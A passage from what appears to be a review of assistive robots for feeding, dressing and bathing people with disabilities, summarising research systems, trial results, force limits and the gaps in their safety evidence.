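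Feeding robots also measure little of what happens after a bite. FEAST's force sensor registers the person taking the food, ADA can use a camera to check whether the fork is empty, and the Barcelona robot tracks the face as it comes forward and moves back. These signals indicate that food has left the utensil, but the person may hold it in their mouth for another minute. Waiting for an open mouth gives some protection, since people usually chew with their mouths closed, but someone who is coughing or gasping also has their mouth open.

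Researchers have tried to detect swallowing from outside the body, using microphones or motion sensors on the neck and electrodes that pick up muscle activity under the chin. A feeding robot could use such a sensor to hold back the next bite until the person has swallowed. But detecting a swallow doesn't show that it was safe. Food can remain in the throat afterwards, and in some people food or drink enters the airway without causing a cough, which clinicians call silent aspiration. A feeding trial therefore can't rule out aspiration just because nobody coughed.

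For now, the main protection is an assessment before the robot is used. A clinician may start by watching the person drink water and listening for a cough or a wet-sounding voice. This check can miss silent aspiration, so people at higher risk may need an X-ray video of their swallowing or an examination with a thin camera passed through the nose. The results can help determine the robot's limits and whether someone needs to stay in the room.

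A robot also needs a plan for when someone chokes. A helper has to clear the airway, and a robot arm in front of the person's face makes that harder. Once the utensil is out of the mouth, the arm should therefore move aside instead of freezing in place, or be light enough for the helper to push away.

### Picking up unfamiliar food

A feeding robot must first get the food onto the fork. ADA has the person tap what they want in a picture of the plate, so it doesn't have to recognize every food. An image model then outlines three possible pieces around that point, and the person chooses one.

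The robot picks up the piece with one of seven fork movements, and it learns which to use from its own successes and failures. The method, called LinUCB, gives each movement a score:

score = predicted chance of success + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose a straight stab has a predicted chance of success of 0.70 and a bonus of only 0.05, because the robot has often tried it on similar food. A tilted stab has a predicted chance of 0.60 but a bonus of 0.20, because the robot has rarely tried it. The robot chooses the tilted stab, which scores 0.80 against 0.75. The bonus shrinks after the attempt whether or not it succeeds, so the robot soon settles on a stab that works.

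FEAST gets its food-handling skills from an earlier system called FLAIR. These include skewering, scooping, twirling and dipping, as well as pushing, grouping and cutting food to prepare it for the fork. FLAIR also chooses the order of bites. It identifies the foods on the plate and the skills each would need, then a language model picks the next bite, weighing the effort of picking it up against what the person asked for and has already eaten. If someone wants alternating bites of pasta and meatballs, the robot should gather the scattered pasta when its turn comes, even though another meatball would be quicker. If they have no preference, it can take whatever is easiest.

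A robot can't reliably predict how food will behave from its appearance, and food can change during a meal. Steak, for example, gets firmer as it cools. SAVOR, a Cornell system from 2025, first estimates properties such as softness and moisture from a picture. It then corrects those estimates using sensor readings taken as the utensil touches the food, and uses them to choose between skills such as skewering and scooping.

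Some food is easier to pick up without a utensil. *RAF-FF* describes a robot that grasps finger foods directly and can also deliver a drink.

### Meals outside the laboratory

Nanavati and colleagues worked with a community researcher, Tyler Schrenk, to list 15 things that can go wrong when a robot feeds someone. For example, the person may cough or press the wrong button, or food may fall off the fork. Schrenk observed that users could fix many of these problems themselves if the robot gave them enough control. Schrenk died before the planned trial at his home, and his friend Jonathan Ko took over.

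Five other people and Ko first ate a meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria:

| Person | Successful pick-ups | Problems the user solved | Researcher interventions | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 of 19 | 8 | 1 | D |
| P2 | 24 of 37 | 2 | 10 | C |
| P3 | 31 of 45 | 7 | 7 | F |
| P4 | 30 of 34 | 22 | 3 | A+ |
| P5 | 23 of 29 | 5 | 1 | B+ |
| Ko | 14 of 18 | 3 | 2 | A |

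Once the food was on the fork, the robot delivered it successfully 94% of the time for P1 and every time for the others. Users dealt with many failed pick-ups and mistaken clicks themselves, through the web app, while researchers moved plates, straightened the fork and restarted software. Most of P4's 22 problems came from pop-ups on his phone.

The grades depended on more than the robot's success rate. A higher share of pick-ups succeeded for P1 than for P2, but P1 gave a lower grade, perhaps because P1 used an earlier, slower version that took almost two and a half minutes per bite. The others typically waited between 60 and 101 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. P3 gave an F because he already had another way to feed himself.

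Ko's home was harder for the robot. In five of his ten meals, it managed at least 80% of pick-ups by itself, and in six it managed at least 80% of deliveries. These were the main failures and what Ko did about them:

- **Face detection.** Poor lighting confused the camera, and Ko didn't want the arm "nearing my eyes" when it might be aiming at the wrong place. When reflections from his forehead caused false detections, a caregiver put a cap on him. At other times he steered the arm to his mouth himself. This took many commands until he found a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his lips, so that one button was enough.
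- **Planning.** Sometimes the software rejected every route to the food because each would have made the arm swing too far. Ko moved the arm to a better starting point and let it try again.
- **Aim.** The camera's mount had been damaged on the way to his home, and the fork landed slightly off-centre, which made food roll away. Ko let the robot move above the food, paused it and steered the rest of the way.

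These solutions depended on Ko being willing and able to operate a robot arm with a mouth-controlled joystick. He found this "weirdly empowering", although he said a meal might take him three times as long. He never managed to stop the fork from approaching at eye level, whatever settings he tried. He also couldn't work while eating, because he types by dictation, which he couldn't do with his mouth full. He enjoyed the robot more at dinner, when he wasn't in a hurry.

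This kind of tinkering is harder in a hospital. *RAF-HI* describes a robot that fed eight meals to two inpatients on a spinal cord injury floor. The trial followed the hospital's usual schedule and cleaning rules, and the patients chose food by voice. The *RAF-HI* page calls this the first use of a feeding robot with hospital inpatients, but the Barcelona trial took place in 2023 and was reported in early 2024.

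The robot picked up food in 182 of 206 attempts and delivered 159 of those bites, so about 77% of attempts ended with food reaching the patient. These success rates were close to those of other research systems. The meals required 36 interventions, or one for every four or five bites delivered. Neither patient found the robot easy to use. Its average usability score was 47.5 out of 100, an F grade, and both patients rated the workload above the usual benchmark.

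Caregivers will also judge a feeding robot by how much work it makes for them. Ko's caregivers said they had no time to set it up on rushed mornings. He expected them to say, "Let me just feed you," if setup took too long, and he thought that would be reasonable.

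## Dressing: pulling a garment over a moving body

About 92% of nursing home residents and home care patients in the United States need help with dressing, according to national figures cited in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Dressing involves longer contact than feeding, because a sleeve rubs along the whole arm for most of a minute while a spoon touches the mouth for only a second or two.

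As the robot pulls a sleeve up a person's arm, the cloth hides the hand, then the forearm and the elbow, from the camera. The person may then bend their elbow slightly without the camera seeing it, and that can be enough to make the sleeve snag.

When a garment snags, the force on the person rises quickly. A loose sleeve slides with little resistance until it catches on a thumb or the point of the elbow. Then it goes taut, and any further movement pulls on the person. If the taut fabric stretches 1 mm per newton, a rigid robot arm that moves another 2 cm adds 20 N.

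Learning to avoid snags takes thousands of attempts, which would be slow and risky with real people, so researchers train robots in simulation. Simulators show fairly well how a garment looks on an arm but get the forces wrong. Simulated cloth is often stretchier and more slippery than real cloth, so a movement that slides a simulated sleeve past the elbow may jam a real one.

### A force limit learned from real arms

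Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained separate neural networks for vision and force. The first is a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. It learned in simulation, by trial and error, to pull sleeves up arms using only camera data. The second was trained on 264 real dressing trials with 11 people. It takes the camera's view, the last five force readings and a movement the robot might make, and predicts how hard the garment will pull on the person a moment later.

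The robot chooses each movement by solving this problem:

choose a to maximize π(a | o), subject to f(o, F, a) ≤ τ

Here a is a possible movement of the gripper, o is the camera's view and F is the recent force readings. π(a | o) is the probability that the vision policy gives to the movement, f is the predicted force, and τ is the force limit. The rule has the same form as the one for combining preferences with safety limits, except that the vision policy takes the place of the learned reward. The software solves it in about 0.065 seconds, as follows:

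1. It draws a batch of possible movements, some from the vision policy and some at random.
2. The force model predicts the force for each one.
3. The software discards every movement with a predicted force above the limit.
4. The robot carries out whichever remaining movement the vision policy rates as most probable.

Suppose the limit is 5.4 N and the policy's most probable movement, straight up the arm, would pull with 7 N. A slightly outward movement is less probable but would pull with 5 N. Moving back towards the hand is very improbable and would pull with only 2 N. The robot moves outward, because moving straight up would exceed the limit and moving back would take the sleeve off again.

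Ten new people, aged 19 to 36, tested the system in 240 trials. They kept one arm still while the robot pulled a hospital gown or a cardigan onto it. The full system covered 81% of the arm's length on average. The vision policy alone covered 71%, as did a version that mixed in random movements. Participants typically agreed that the force was appropriate and the process comfortable, and they rated the full system significantly higher than both alternatives.

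The force limit made the robot safer and also helped it get further. The vision policy often pulled the garment into a kind of snag that seldom occurred in simulation, and the limit steered the robot away before the cloth jammed.

The force still sometimes exceeded the limit. Averaged over time, the excess was 0.089 N, compared with 0.34 to 0.39 N for the alternatives. This average can hide short, strong pulls. A robot that pulled 5 N over the limit for just under one second in a 50-second trial would produce about the same figure. In 4% of steps, every movement in the batch had a predicted force above the limit, and the robot took the one with the lowest prediction. A care robot should instead stop and slacken the sleeve. In the trials, a separate check stopped the robot if the measured force exceeded 15 N.

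In simulation, the team also compared the method with several others that subtract points for excessive force. One of those covered slightly more of the arm, 77% against 74%, but exceeded the force limit by about nine times as much. It also needed more than 8,000 practice runs in the simulator that stood in for the real world, while the force model needed 225.

Sun and colleagues chose the 5.4 N threshold from the forces in earlier successful trials and thought it would be comfortable, so it isn't based on evidence about injury. They describe the threshold as set by the user, so the care recipient could ask for a gentler pull. But the robot senses force only at its wrist, so it can't distinguish a snug sleeve from one caught on a thumb, or measure how much the cloth drags on the skin.

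### When the arm moves

Most volunteers in a later Carnegie Mellon study had tired arms by the end of a session, even though they were all in their twenties. Many care recipients also have tremors or spasms, or can't hold an arm up at all. Hao, Wang and colleagues developed a system that lets the person move while being dressed (*Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, 2025).

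The earlier force model works poorly here because the pull on a moving arm depends on where the arm goes next, which the model can't know. In simulations with moving arms, the earlier system covered 37% of the upper arm, hardly more than the 36% that vision achieved alone. The new system covered 64%. Its training has three stages:

1. A vision policy learns in simulation, seeing only the part of the arm that the cloth leaves bare. The earlier robot recorded the whole arm before it started and assumed that the arm stayed there.
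2. This policy dresses eight real people in 192 trials while they move their arms. A vision-language model then looks at pairs of pictures from these trials and judges which shows the jacket further on. Its judgments are unreliable, so the team adds an equal number of pairs in which the later picture simply counts as better. The software fits a reward function to all these pairs, using the same choice formula as for pairwise comparisons by people. This reward measures only progress, not anyone's preferences.
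3. The policy trains further on the recordings, now with force readings. The readings rescale and shift the network's visual features, so the same picture can lead to a different movement when the sleeve is pulling hard.

Twelve people aged 21 to 39 then took part in 264 trials, 168 of them with the new policy. The researchers bought two garments with long, narrow sleeves that didn't stretch, and neither had appeared in the training trials. Participants made seven kinds of movement, with these average results for the new policy:

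| Movement | Whole arm covered | Upper arm covered |
|---|---|---|
| Waving | 93% | 87% |
| Using a phone | 92% | 86% |
| Taking a bottle | 92% | 84% |
| Scratching the head | 86% | 73% |
| Improvised movement | 86% | 74% |
| Rubbing the nose | 84% | 74% |
| Lowering the arm | 60% | 40% |

Across all the trials, the policy covered 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. In a comparison with 48 matched trials per method, it covered more of the arm than vision alone or the earlier force-limited system, and participants rated it significantly higher than both on nearly every question. The exception was how well the robot coped with their movements, where the policy's lead over vision alone was not significant.

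Lowering the arm caused the most trouble, and someone whose arm drops from weakness would make much the same movement. The garment hid almost the whole arm from the camera, and some people pulled the sleeve and the gripper down with considerable force. In one failure, the cloth caught beneath the elbow. In another, while the person was scratching their head, the robot turned towards the shoulder before the sleeve had reached the elbow and moved sideways in front of them.

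The new policy also treats force differently. Training subtracts a penalty:

penalty = 0.1 × (force / 8 N)², up to a maximum of 0.1

The penalty is 0.025 points for a pull of 4 N and 0.1 for a pull of 8 N, but it is still 0.1 at 16 N. The penalty therefore doesn't favour 8 N over 16 N, and only a separate stop at 18 N limits the force. Hao and colleagues argue that choosing low-force movements doesn't always get a person dressed, and their results support this. A care robot could still combine an adaptive policy with a firm force limit, as long as it could safely slacken the sleeve when it reached the limit.

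*Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Carnegie Mellon researchers with the same surnames) describes a newer system from Hong Kong Polytechnic University that follows the arm by camera alone. Its policy learned from 210 demonstrations in which an operator steered the robot to dress someone who was keeping still. To cope with movement, the software finds the patch of bare arm just ahead of the sleeve, works out how it has moved since the policy last planned, and shifts the robot's path by the same amount. Matching the patch takes less than a hundredth of a second, while each step of the Carnegie Mellon robot takes about a second.

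In tests with nine people, this tracking helped most clearly with a windbreaker. The robot covered 83% of the arm with tracking and 50% without it. Tracking made little difference with a vest or a shirt. The robot covered the whole arm during simple movements such as waving, but only half of it when people reached out to receive an object. In a separate test, performance began to drop when the arm swung 80 cm or more nearly once a second, so the tracking might well fail during a violent spasm.

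The arm also had to stay still until the hand was in the sleeve. The robot's safety stop was set at 120 N, which is below the industrial limit for clamping a forearm but many times higher than the Carnegie Mellon stops. A pull that strong could badly injure someone with a contracture.

### What a safety proof covers

All these systems rest on tests. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, wanted a mathematical guarantee. Planners usually define safety as never touching the person, which makes dressing nearly impossible because the gripper has to stay close to the arm. A robot that must avoid everywhere the arm might go can end up not moving at all. Li and colleagues therefore count a movement as safe if it either avoids a collision or keeps any collision gentle. They measure gentleness with this formula:

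impact = (1 + e) × relative speed / (1/robot's mass + 1/hand's mass)

The number e describes how much the robot and the hand bounce apart, from 0 for no bounce to 1 for a perfect bounce. The impact depends on the difference between their velocities, so the robot can move quickly if the hand is moving the same way. With no bounce, the limit in the dressing test would allow a relative speed of 0.75 metres per second for the 4 kg robot and 2 kg forearm used earlier to calculate speed limits.

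The planner learns how the person's hand tends to move and how uncertain that prediction is. It then computes one region that covers the hand's possible future positions and another that covers its possible velocities. At every step of a plan, the robot must either stay outside the position region or move slowly enough relative to every velocity in the velocity region. Each plan must also end with the robot at rest, so if the planner can't find a new plan in time, the robot finishes the old one and stops.

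The guarantee is that the person stays safe throughout the session with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. This is much stronger than a guarantee for each step. A robot that is 99.9% likely to be safe at each of 500 independent steps has only about a 61% chance of completing all of them safely.

However, the proof depends on three assumptions, and dressing a care recipient could break each of them:

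| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| The hand's next movement depends only on where the hand and the robot are now | A tremor, or a sudden itch |
| The hand moves smoothly, even during a collision, and the planner knows how smoothly | A spasm |
| Once the robot stops, the person stays in the expected area and doesn't get hurt | A taut sleeve that keeps pulling |

The proof also leaves out the garment. It covers collisions between the robot and the person, but a sleeve can wrench a person's thumb even if the robot never hits them.

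The dressing test was a demonstration with one person, whose fist was already through the armhole of a sleeveless jacket. The software assumed that the elbow would never bend. It also used a narrower margin of uncertainty than the theory requires, because the theoretical margin would have been too restrictive for the robot to finish the task, so the formal guarantee didn't strictly apply. When the gripper had to stay within 8 cm of the arm, the robot finished in 29 seconds, while a version that had to avoid all contact took 224 seconds. According to Li and colleagues, the two were about equally efficient once the robot could move up to 9 cm away. The test therefore supports the new definition of safety for tight armholes, but provides little evidence about how often people would get hurt.

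### Fitting the movement to one person

A robot can avoid some dangerous pulls if it knows how far a particular person's arm can go. Gao, Chang and Demiris, and later Zhang, Cully and Demiris, used cameras to model a user's range of motion and planned how to put a vest on that person. Aliasghari and Nejat describe a personal model that includes comfort zones as well as movement limits. The robot builds this model by recording where the person's restricted arm goes as they move it at random.

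A model built from the arm movements a person shows the robot suits someone with a stiff shoulder, but not someone who can't move the arm. Weakness can also make the range of motion look smaller than the joint allows. A therapist can tell weakness from stiffness by gently moving the arm, and should check the model from time to time because pain and stiffness vary.

Kapusta and colleagues (2019) used simulation to find plans in which the person and the robot take turns, based on the person's abilities and impairments. For instance, someone might hold out a hand, let the robot pull the sleeve to the elbow, and then straighten the arm. This keeps people involved in dressing themselves, although Hao and colleagues object that such plans demand sustained effort and don't allow for movements that get in the way.

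In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019), Clegg, Erickson and colleagues trained a simulated person and a simulated robot together, so that both could move at once. The person had involuntary movements, a stiff elbow or weak muscles. The robot wasn't given the severity of the impairment, so it had to respond to what it sensed. A pair trained without any impairment succeeded in every attempt with involuntary movements, but in only 57% of attempts with a stiff elbow and 53% with weak muscles. Training on those two impairments greatly improved the results.

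The simulated robot also learned alarming behaviors, such as stretching the garment against the person's neck and shoving them. When the researchers penalized force heavily from the start, the robot kept the gown just out of reach and never dressed anyone. They got better results by training it to dress the person first and raising the penalty afterwards. With an able person, the share of attempts in which the force stayed below 50 N rose from 9% to 95%. With a weak person, who is less able to resist a hard pull, it reached only 65%.

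Clegg and colleagues then tested a trained policy on hardware, using a PR2 robot to dress a humanoid robot. The PR2 put a gown sleeve on the humanoid's straight arm in 18 of 20 attempts and on its bent arm in all 20, with forces no higher than 8.35 N. Testing on a robot first is sensible because nobody can get hurt, but the humanoid's arm has no soft skin or loose flesh for a sleeve to drag on.

A person's range of motion doesn't determine how they want to be dressed. Canal and colleagues list different ways to fit a shoe. A movement model could rule out those that require the person to hold up a foot for too long, and the person could choose among the rest. The sleeve-pulling policies from Carnegie Mellon and Hong Kong don't learn such preferences. They pull the sleeve toward the shoulder by whatever route works, even if the person would prefer a pause at the elbow.

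### The second sleeve

Almost every experiment described so far ends with one sleeve on one arm, and most begin with the robot already holding the garment. Putting a coat on someone is harder because the first sleeve holds the coat against the body and leaves less slack for the second. Caregivers usually start with the weaker or stiffer arm, while the garment still has plenty of slack. Hospital gowns are easier because they fit loosely and open at the back, so a robot can put them on from the front.

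A second robot arm can help even with a single sleeve. In *Do You Need a Hand?* (Zhu, Gienger and colleagues, 2023), one robot arm holds the person's hand to support and guide their arm, while the other pulls the sleeve onto it. That could suit someone who can't keep an arm raised, though it gives the robot a second way to overextend a joint. *Bimanual Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses both robot arms on the garment. Its method is designed for tight clothes, where a single gripper tends to pull the armhole into a narrow slot that jams on the arm.

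*Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation* (Liu, Han and Wang, 2026) uses two robot arms to put a whole coat on a person, holding either side of the collar from behind. The system puts on the first sleeve, adjusts the position of the coat and the person's arm, and then puts on the second. Earlier methods tried to put on both sleeves at once, which fails if the person's hands are further apart than the coat is wide. The system also predicts how the person will move, since some people reach for the sleeve and others let the coat carry their arm along.

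While the robot works, a fast simulation estimates where the cloth is, including parts the cameras can't see. The simulation also calculates how a small movement of each gripper would shift the sleeves, and the robot uses this to choose its next movement. A simpler calculation runs more often and corrects for unexpected movements in between. Liu and colleagues report that the system dressed people in different poses and in different coats. It works out each coat's shape from its cameras, but someone has to supply the coat's weight, stiffness and friction against the person, which few people have measured for their clothes.

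## Bathing: sustained contact with skin

A washing robot has to keep pressing on bare skin while it moves. Too little force leaves soap and dirt behind, and too much hurts the person. The skin is curved and wet, and it moves whenever the person breathes, shifts or has a spasm.

Compliant control reduces the effect of a misjudged position, but it doesn't keep the force steady. Suppose a robot with a stiffness of 300 N/m aims its washcloth 1 cm below the surface of a forearm, so that the cloth presses with 3 N. If the forearm is 1 cm lower than the robot estimated, the cloth hardly touches it, and if it is 1 cm higher, the force doubles to 6 N. A washing robot can keep the force steadier if it also measures the force and moves the cloth in or out to correct it.

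Water changes how much the cloth drags. Soapy skin is slippery, but damp skin tends to grip a cloth more than dry skin does. A cloth that presses with 5 N drags on the skin with 1 N if the coefficient of friction is 0.2 and with 4 N if it is 0.8, so a robot that controls only the downward force could still tear fragile skin.

### How caregivers press

In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) recorded three clinicians washing six able-bodied adults with wet wipes, to find out what good washing looks like. The clinicians wore gloves with 65 pressure sensors each, and cameras tracked markers on the gloves and on the adults being washed.

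The clinicians' gentle strokes were often below about 0.04 N, too light for the sensors to detect. When the clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand steadying the person. A two-armed robot therefore needs a carefully chosen force limit on its supporting arm as well as on its washing arm. The people being washed also moved a lot, both on their own and in response to the washing.

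The team then had a soft robot hand repeat a clinician's recorded back wash on a mannequin, at a twentieth of the original speed. When the robot only replayed the movement, it pressed much harder than the clinician had, and the mannequin shook. The researchers added feedback so that the arm moved inwards until the total pressure on its glove matched the recording, and backed away if the pressure rose above that level.

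This worked better but created a new danger. Friction sometimes curled the robot's fingers under, and the glove then couldn't reach the target pressure however far the arm pushed. The team fixed this with a time limit. Any robot that pushes until a sensor shows enough force needs a similar limit, because the reading can stay low while the force on the person rises. Lakshmipathy and colleagues say their system isn't ready for people, mainly because it assumes the body stays still.

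### Washing, rinsing and drying a forearm

Madan, Valdez and colleagues (2024), in *RABBIT*, describe a robot that goes through all three stages of a bed bath. It works as follows:

1. A camera above the bed finds the joints of the person lying there, and the robot moves its tool over the forearm.
2. A colour camera and a thermal camera on the arm photograph the skin. A neural network labels each part of the picture as background, dry skin, water or soap.
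3. The software chooses the area to treat, which is dry skin for washing, soapy skin for rinsing and wet skin for drying.
4. It plans strokes across that area and carries them out with a set force.

Lather is easy to spot. A thin film of water is almost invisible to an ordinary camera, but it shows up in a thermal image because it is cooler than the skin. The team trained the network on pictures of people's arms and of a manikin's arm. They painted the manikin's arm in six skin tones, warmed it to skin temperature and sometimes covered it with hair.

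The researchers scored the network by how well its outline of the wet areas overlapped with the correct one. A network that used colour alone scored 75%. Adding thermal images raised the score to 79%, and training on coarse thermal images before sharper ones raised it to 89%.

The water in the manikin pictures was about 20°C, which many people would find cold for a wash. Water closer to skin temperature would stand out less, so the robot might have the most trouble detecting water at the temperature people find most comfortable.

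The robot imitates caregivers' strokes. It washes by moving the sponge continuously up and down the arm. It rinses with straight strokes in one direction, so that the sponge's front edge collects soap while its back edge releases water. It dries by patting, lifting the sponge between positions to avoid dragging it across skin that blisters or tears easily.

A spring-mounted sponge and compliant control software both limit the force on the skin. The sponge hangs from a plate on four weak springs, so it can tilt to fit the person's arm even when the force readings are poor, and wires stop it from sliding too far sideways. The robot uses compliant control along the path. Once the sponge touches skin, the robot prioritizes maintaining the chosen force over following the planned height. The robot's arm is stiffer for washing and rinsing than for patting.

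Twelve people each tried RABBIT on one forearm. Eleven had no mobility limitations and were 24 years old on average. The twelfth was 45 and had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. After trials of each stage, the robot did the full sequence by itself. Participants rated its comfort at 4.83 out of 5 on average. Given the reported spread, eleven of them must have rated it 5 and one must have rated it 3. They rated its performance at 4.33 on average.

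The ratings are good evidence that a robot can wash a forearm comfortably, but weaker evidence that it gets the arm clean, since the researchers asked people how well it had covered the area and didn't measure how much soap was left. The participant with multiple sclerosis said the worst discomfort came from soap and water left under the arm. The robot also locates the arm only once, at the start, and doesn't adjust a stroke once it has begun. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need to react faster to cope with a tremor.

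### Sensing skin through a wet cloth

A washcloth hides the skin under it from a camera. Capacitive sensing gets round this. A piece of copper foil, called an electrode, produces a weak electric field. Because the body conducts electricity, a limb that enters the field raises the electrode's capacitance, its ability to store charge. For one electrode, the distance to the limb is roughly:

distance = α / (capacitance + β)

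The constants α and β come from fitting the formula to measurements. The reading rises as the limb gets closer, so the robot can slow down or change course before it touches anyone.

In *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing*, Erickson, Clever and colleagues (2019) put six electrodes in a grid on a flat tool. A limb that is tilted or off-centre is closer to some electrodes than to others. A neural network estimates the limb's height, sideways position and two angles from half a second of readings. The researchers trained the network on one person's arm and leg, then retrained it with a wet washcloth over the electrodes, because wet cloth changes the readings considerably.

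To wash someone, a PR2 robot kept the sensor about 1 cm from the limb, close enough for the cloth to touch the skin, and moved it along the limb at 2 cm per second. It pressed with less than 6 N on average and was set to stop at 20 N. In trials with four able-bodied people aged 18 to 27, the robot removed all the visible powder from the arm in 7 of 8 attempts and from the leg in 6 of 8.

With the 20 N threshold, the force could briefly exceed three times the average before the robot stopped. The sensor tracked moving arms, but the team tested this while the robot was putting a hospital gown on someone, not washing them. Metal jewellery can disturb the readings, and a network trained on one person may not suit someone with very thin or very large limbs.

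A flat tool also misses the underside of a limb. *SkinGrip* (Liu, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with two soft fingers that wrap around the arm or leg under a washcloth. Electrodes in the fingers detect whether the fingers are touching the skin all the way round, and motors tighten or loosen the grip as the limb gets thinner or thicker.

Twelve able-bodied people took part in 96 trials, half with SkinGrip and half with a flat, rigid tool. The researchers put rings of shaving cream on each limb and compared photographs from before and after cleaning. SkinGrip removed 88.8% of the cream from arms and 81.4% from lower legs in two passes. The rigid tool removed 63.4% and 55.4% in three passes, and less than 40% from the undersides. All 12 participants preferred SkinGrip, mainly because it cleaned more of the limb.

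A support held the limb still and off the bed throughout, so the results don't show how SkinGrip would perform during a spasm. A person whose arm jerks can move away from a flat tool more easily than from fingers that encircle the arm. The fingers should therefore open automatically if something goes wrong.

Capacitance is also a poor measure of tightness. The reading rises as the fingers close but levels off once they squeeze the skin, so it doesn't show whether a grip is snug or painful. Liu and colleagues set the tightness by asking each participant what felt comfortable. Someone with no feeling in their legs couldn't answer, so for them the robot would need a separate limit on how hard its motors pull.

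A much smaller machine might avoid some of these forces. Liu, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of a Meso-Scale Wearable Robot for Bathing Assistance*, built a 63-gram robot that crawls along a limb and pulls a loop of cloth behind it. It removed about 94% of the powder from one experimenter's forearm. But someone has to fasten the loop around the arm first, and the researchers found that a tight loop of non-stretch cloth could make the robot stick.

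### Lifting an arm to reach the skin beneath

To wash the underside of an arm resting on a mattress, a caregiver or robot must first move the arm. In *Manip4Care*, Koh and Qureshi (2025) simulated two robot arms, one to hold and move the person's arm and the other to wipe it.

Their software treats the robot and the person's arm as a single chain, linked where the robot grips. For every movement it considers, it calculates the angles of the person's shoulder and elbow. If an angle is outside the allowed range, the software changes it to the nearest allowed value and works out where the robot's hand would have to be. If the software can't find a valid position, the robot waits.

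The lifting robot moved the person's arm to its target within a minute in 97 of 100 trials with the person lying down and 92 of 100 with the person sitting. The wiping robot covered about 50% of its target points when the lifting robot moved the arm, and 5% when the arm stayed still. Excluding positions from which the wiping robot couldn't reach any of the points raises the 5% to 14%.

Koh and Qureshi repeated the test with shoulder ranges typical of different age groups. Joints went past their limits by less than half a degree on average, but in the worst case, with a seated person in the 60 to 79 group, the shoulder rotated about 28 degrees too far. The worst case matters more here than the average because that much rotation could seriously injure someone with a stiff shoulder.

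In the simulation, the person's arm is also rigid and passive, and the grip never slips. A real arm has soft skin that slides over muscle, and a spastic arm resists being moved. The only physical test used a mannequin whose shoulder turned in one direction.

### Contact along the whole arm

Caregivers often use their forearms to support a leg or roll someone onto their side, which spreads the load. Most robots touch people only with the hand or a tool. Madan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TACTIC*, describe a controller that lets a robot use its whole arm. The arm carries 22 touch pads, and a camera above the bed measures colour and distance. About 12 times a second, the software does the following:

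1. It combines the camera and touch data into a map of where the arm is touching the person or about to.
2. It generates 100 possible movements, each covering the next fifth of a second. It favours movements that change how hard the arm is pressing. If a contact has already reached the force limit, it removes any motion that would push further in.
3. It predicts the result of each movement in two ways. Ordinary geometry gives the arm's position, and a neural network predicts where contact will begin or end. A simple spring formula then estimates the forces.
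4. It scores the movements for progress and safety, and carries out the start of the best plan.

The safety score includes a penalty equal to the square of the amount by which the predicted force exceeds the limit. With a limit of 10 N, the penalty would be 4 points for a force of 12 N and 100 points for a force of 20 N, before weighting. As with other penalties, enough progress on the task could outweigh the penalty for a small excess. Nothing can outweigh the rule in step 2, but it takes effect only once the force has reached the limit.

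In a simulated bed bath, TACTIC succeeded in 79.5% of trials, compared with 51.6% for DreamerV3, a method that learns to predict the results of its actions without the built-in geometry. The team then tested a real robot on a life-size manikin. They compared TACTIC with Diffusion Policy, which learns to imitate demonstrations, and with a skilled person operating the robot remotely:

| Controller | Rolled the manikin onto its side | Repositioned its legs | Average moments above the force limit, rolling | Average moments above the force limit, legs |
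|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 141 | 51 |
| TACTIC | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 104 | 38 |
| Diffusion Policy | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 151 | 61 |

TACTIC clearly did better than imitation alone, though it also learned from recordings of exploratory movements, which may explain some of the gap. It exceeded the force limit less often than the human operator did, but still many times, and it failed in about a third of its attempts. The manikin weighed 21 kg, less than a third as much as a 70 kg adult, so a real person would put much more load on the arm.

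Madan and colleagues state that TACTIC provides no formal safety guarantees, and they expect it to work alongside compliant control, emergency stops and other safeguards. The touch pads leave parts of the arm uncovered. They also don't measure sideways force, so they can't detect whether the arm is dragging on fragile skin. The researchers haven't yet tested TACTIC on people.

### What the robots learn about preferences

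These washing systems adjust very little apart from pressure to suit each person. RABBIT used the same starting force for everyone, and the researchers changed it if the person found it uncomfortable. SkinGrip used a similar method to choose a comfortable tightness. Neither robot kept learning during the wash.

Robots that learn from caregivers may not learn what the person being washed wants. In the glove recordings, the clinicians decided what counted as mild or strong pressure. Liu and colleagues describe VTTB, a system by Gu and colleagues in which a Baxter robot uses vision and touch to imitate washing movements and follow the contours of different bodies. It could have the same problem, because a robot that accurately copied a caregiver who pressed too hard would also press too hard.

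*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) learns how much contact a person accepts on each part of the body. This matters when a robot reaches across someone to wash the far arm and touches them in several places. If the robot eases off the stomach, it may press harder on the shoulder, so it needs information about which the person minds more.

PrioriTouch gives each body part a comfort threshold, with starting values from a survey of people's preferences. It also ranks the robot's aims, such as keeping contact with the stomach below its threshold or keeping the sponge on its path. The robot satisfies the top aim first, then uses its remaining freedom of movement for the next one. If the person says "my stomach hurts a bit", the software slightly lowers the stomach's threshold. The robot moves away, tries different rankings in a simulation of the person and the bed, and resumes with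 the one it has learned.

Practising in simulation spares the person a series of uncomfortable experiments if the simulated forces are accurate. But a body part that is ranked low may receive more force than its comfort threshold allows, so an area with a pressure sore or broken rib needs a separate safety limit.

None of these systems learns the order in which someone wants to be washed, how warm they like the water or which areas they want left alone. People can express most of these wishes in a sentence, so a robot could simply ask. Some of them also have a safety side:

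- **Water temperature.** A person who can't feel heat may not notice a scald, so they should choose a temperature below a fixed maximum.
- **Order.** Whether the arms or legs come first is a matter of taste, but washing the face after the groin with the same cloth can spread germs.
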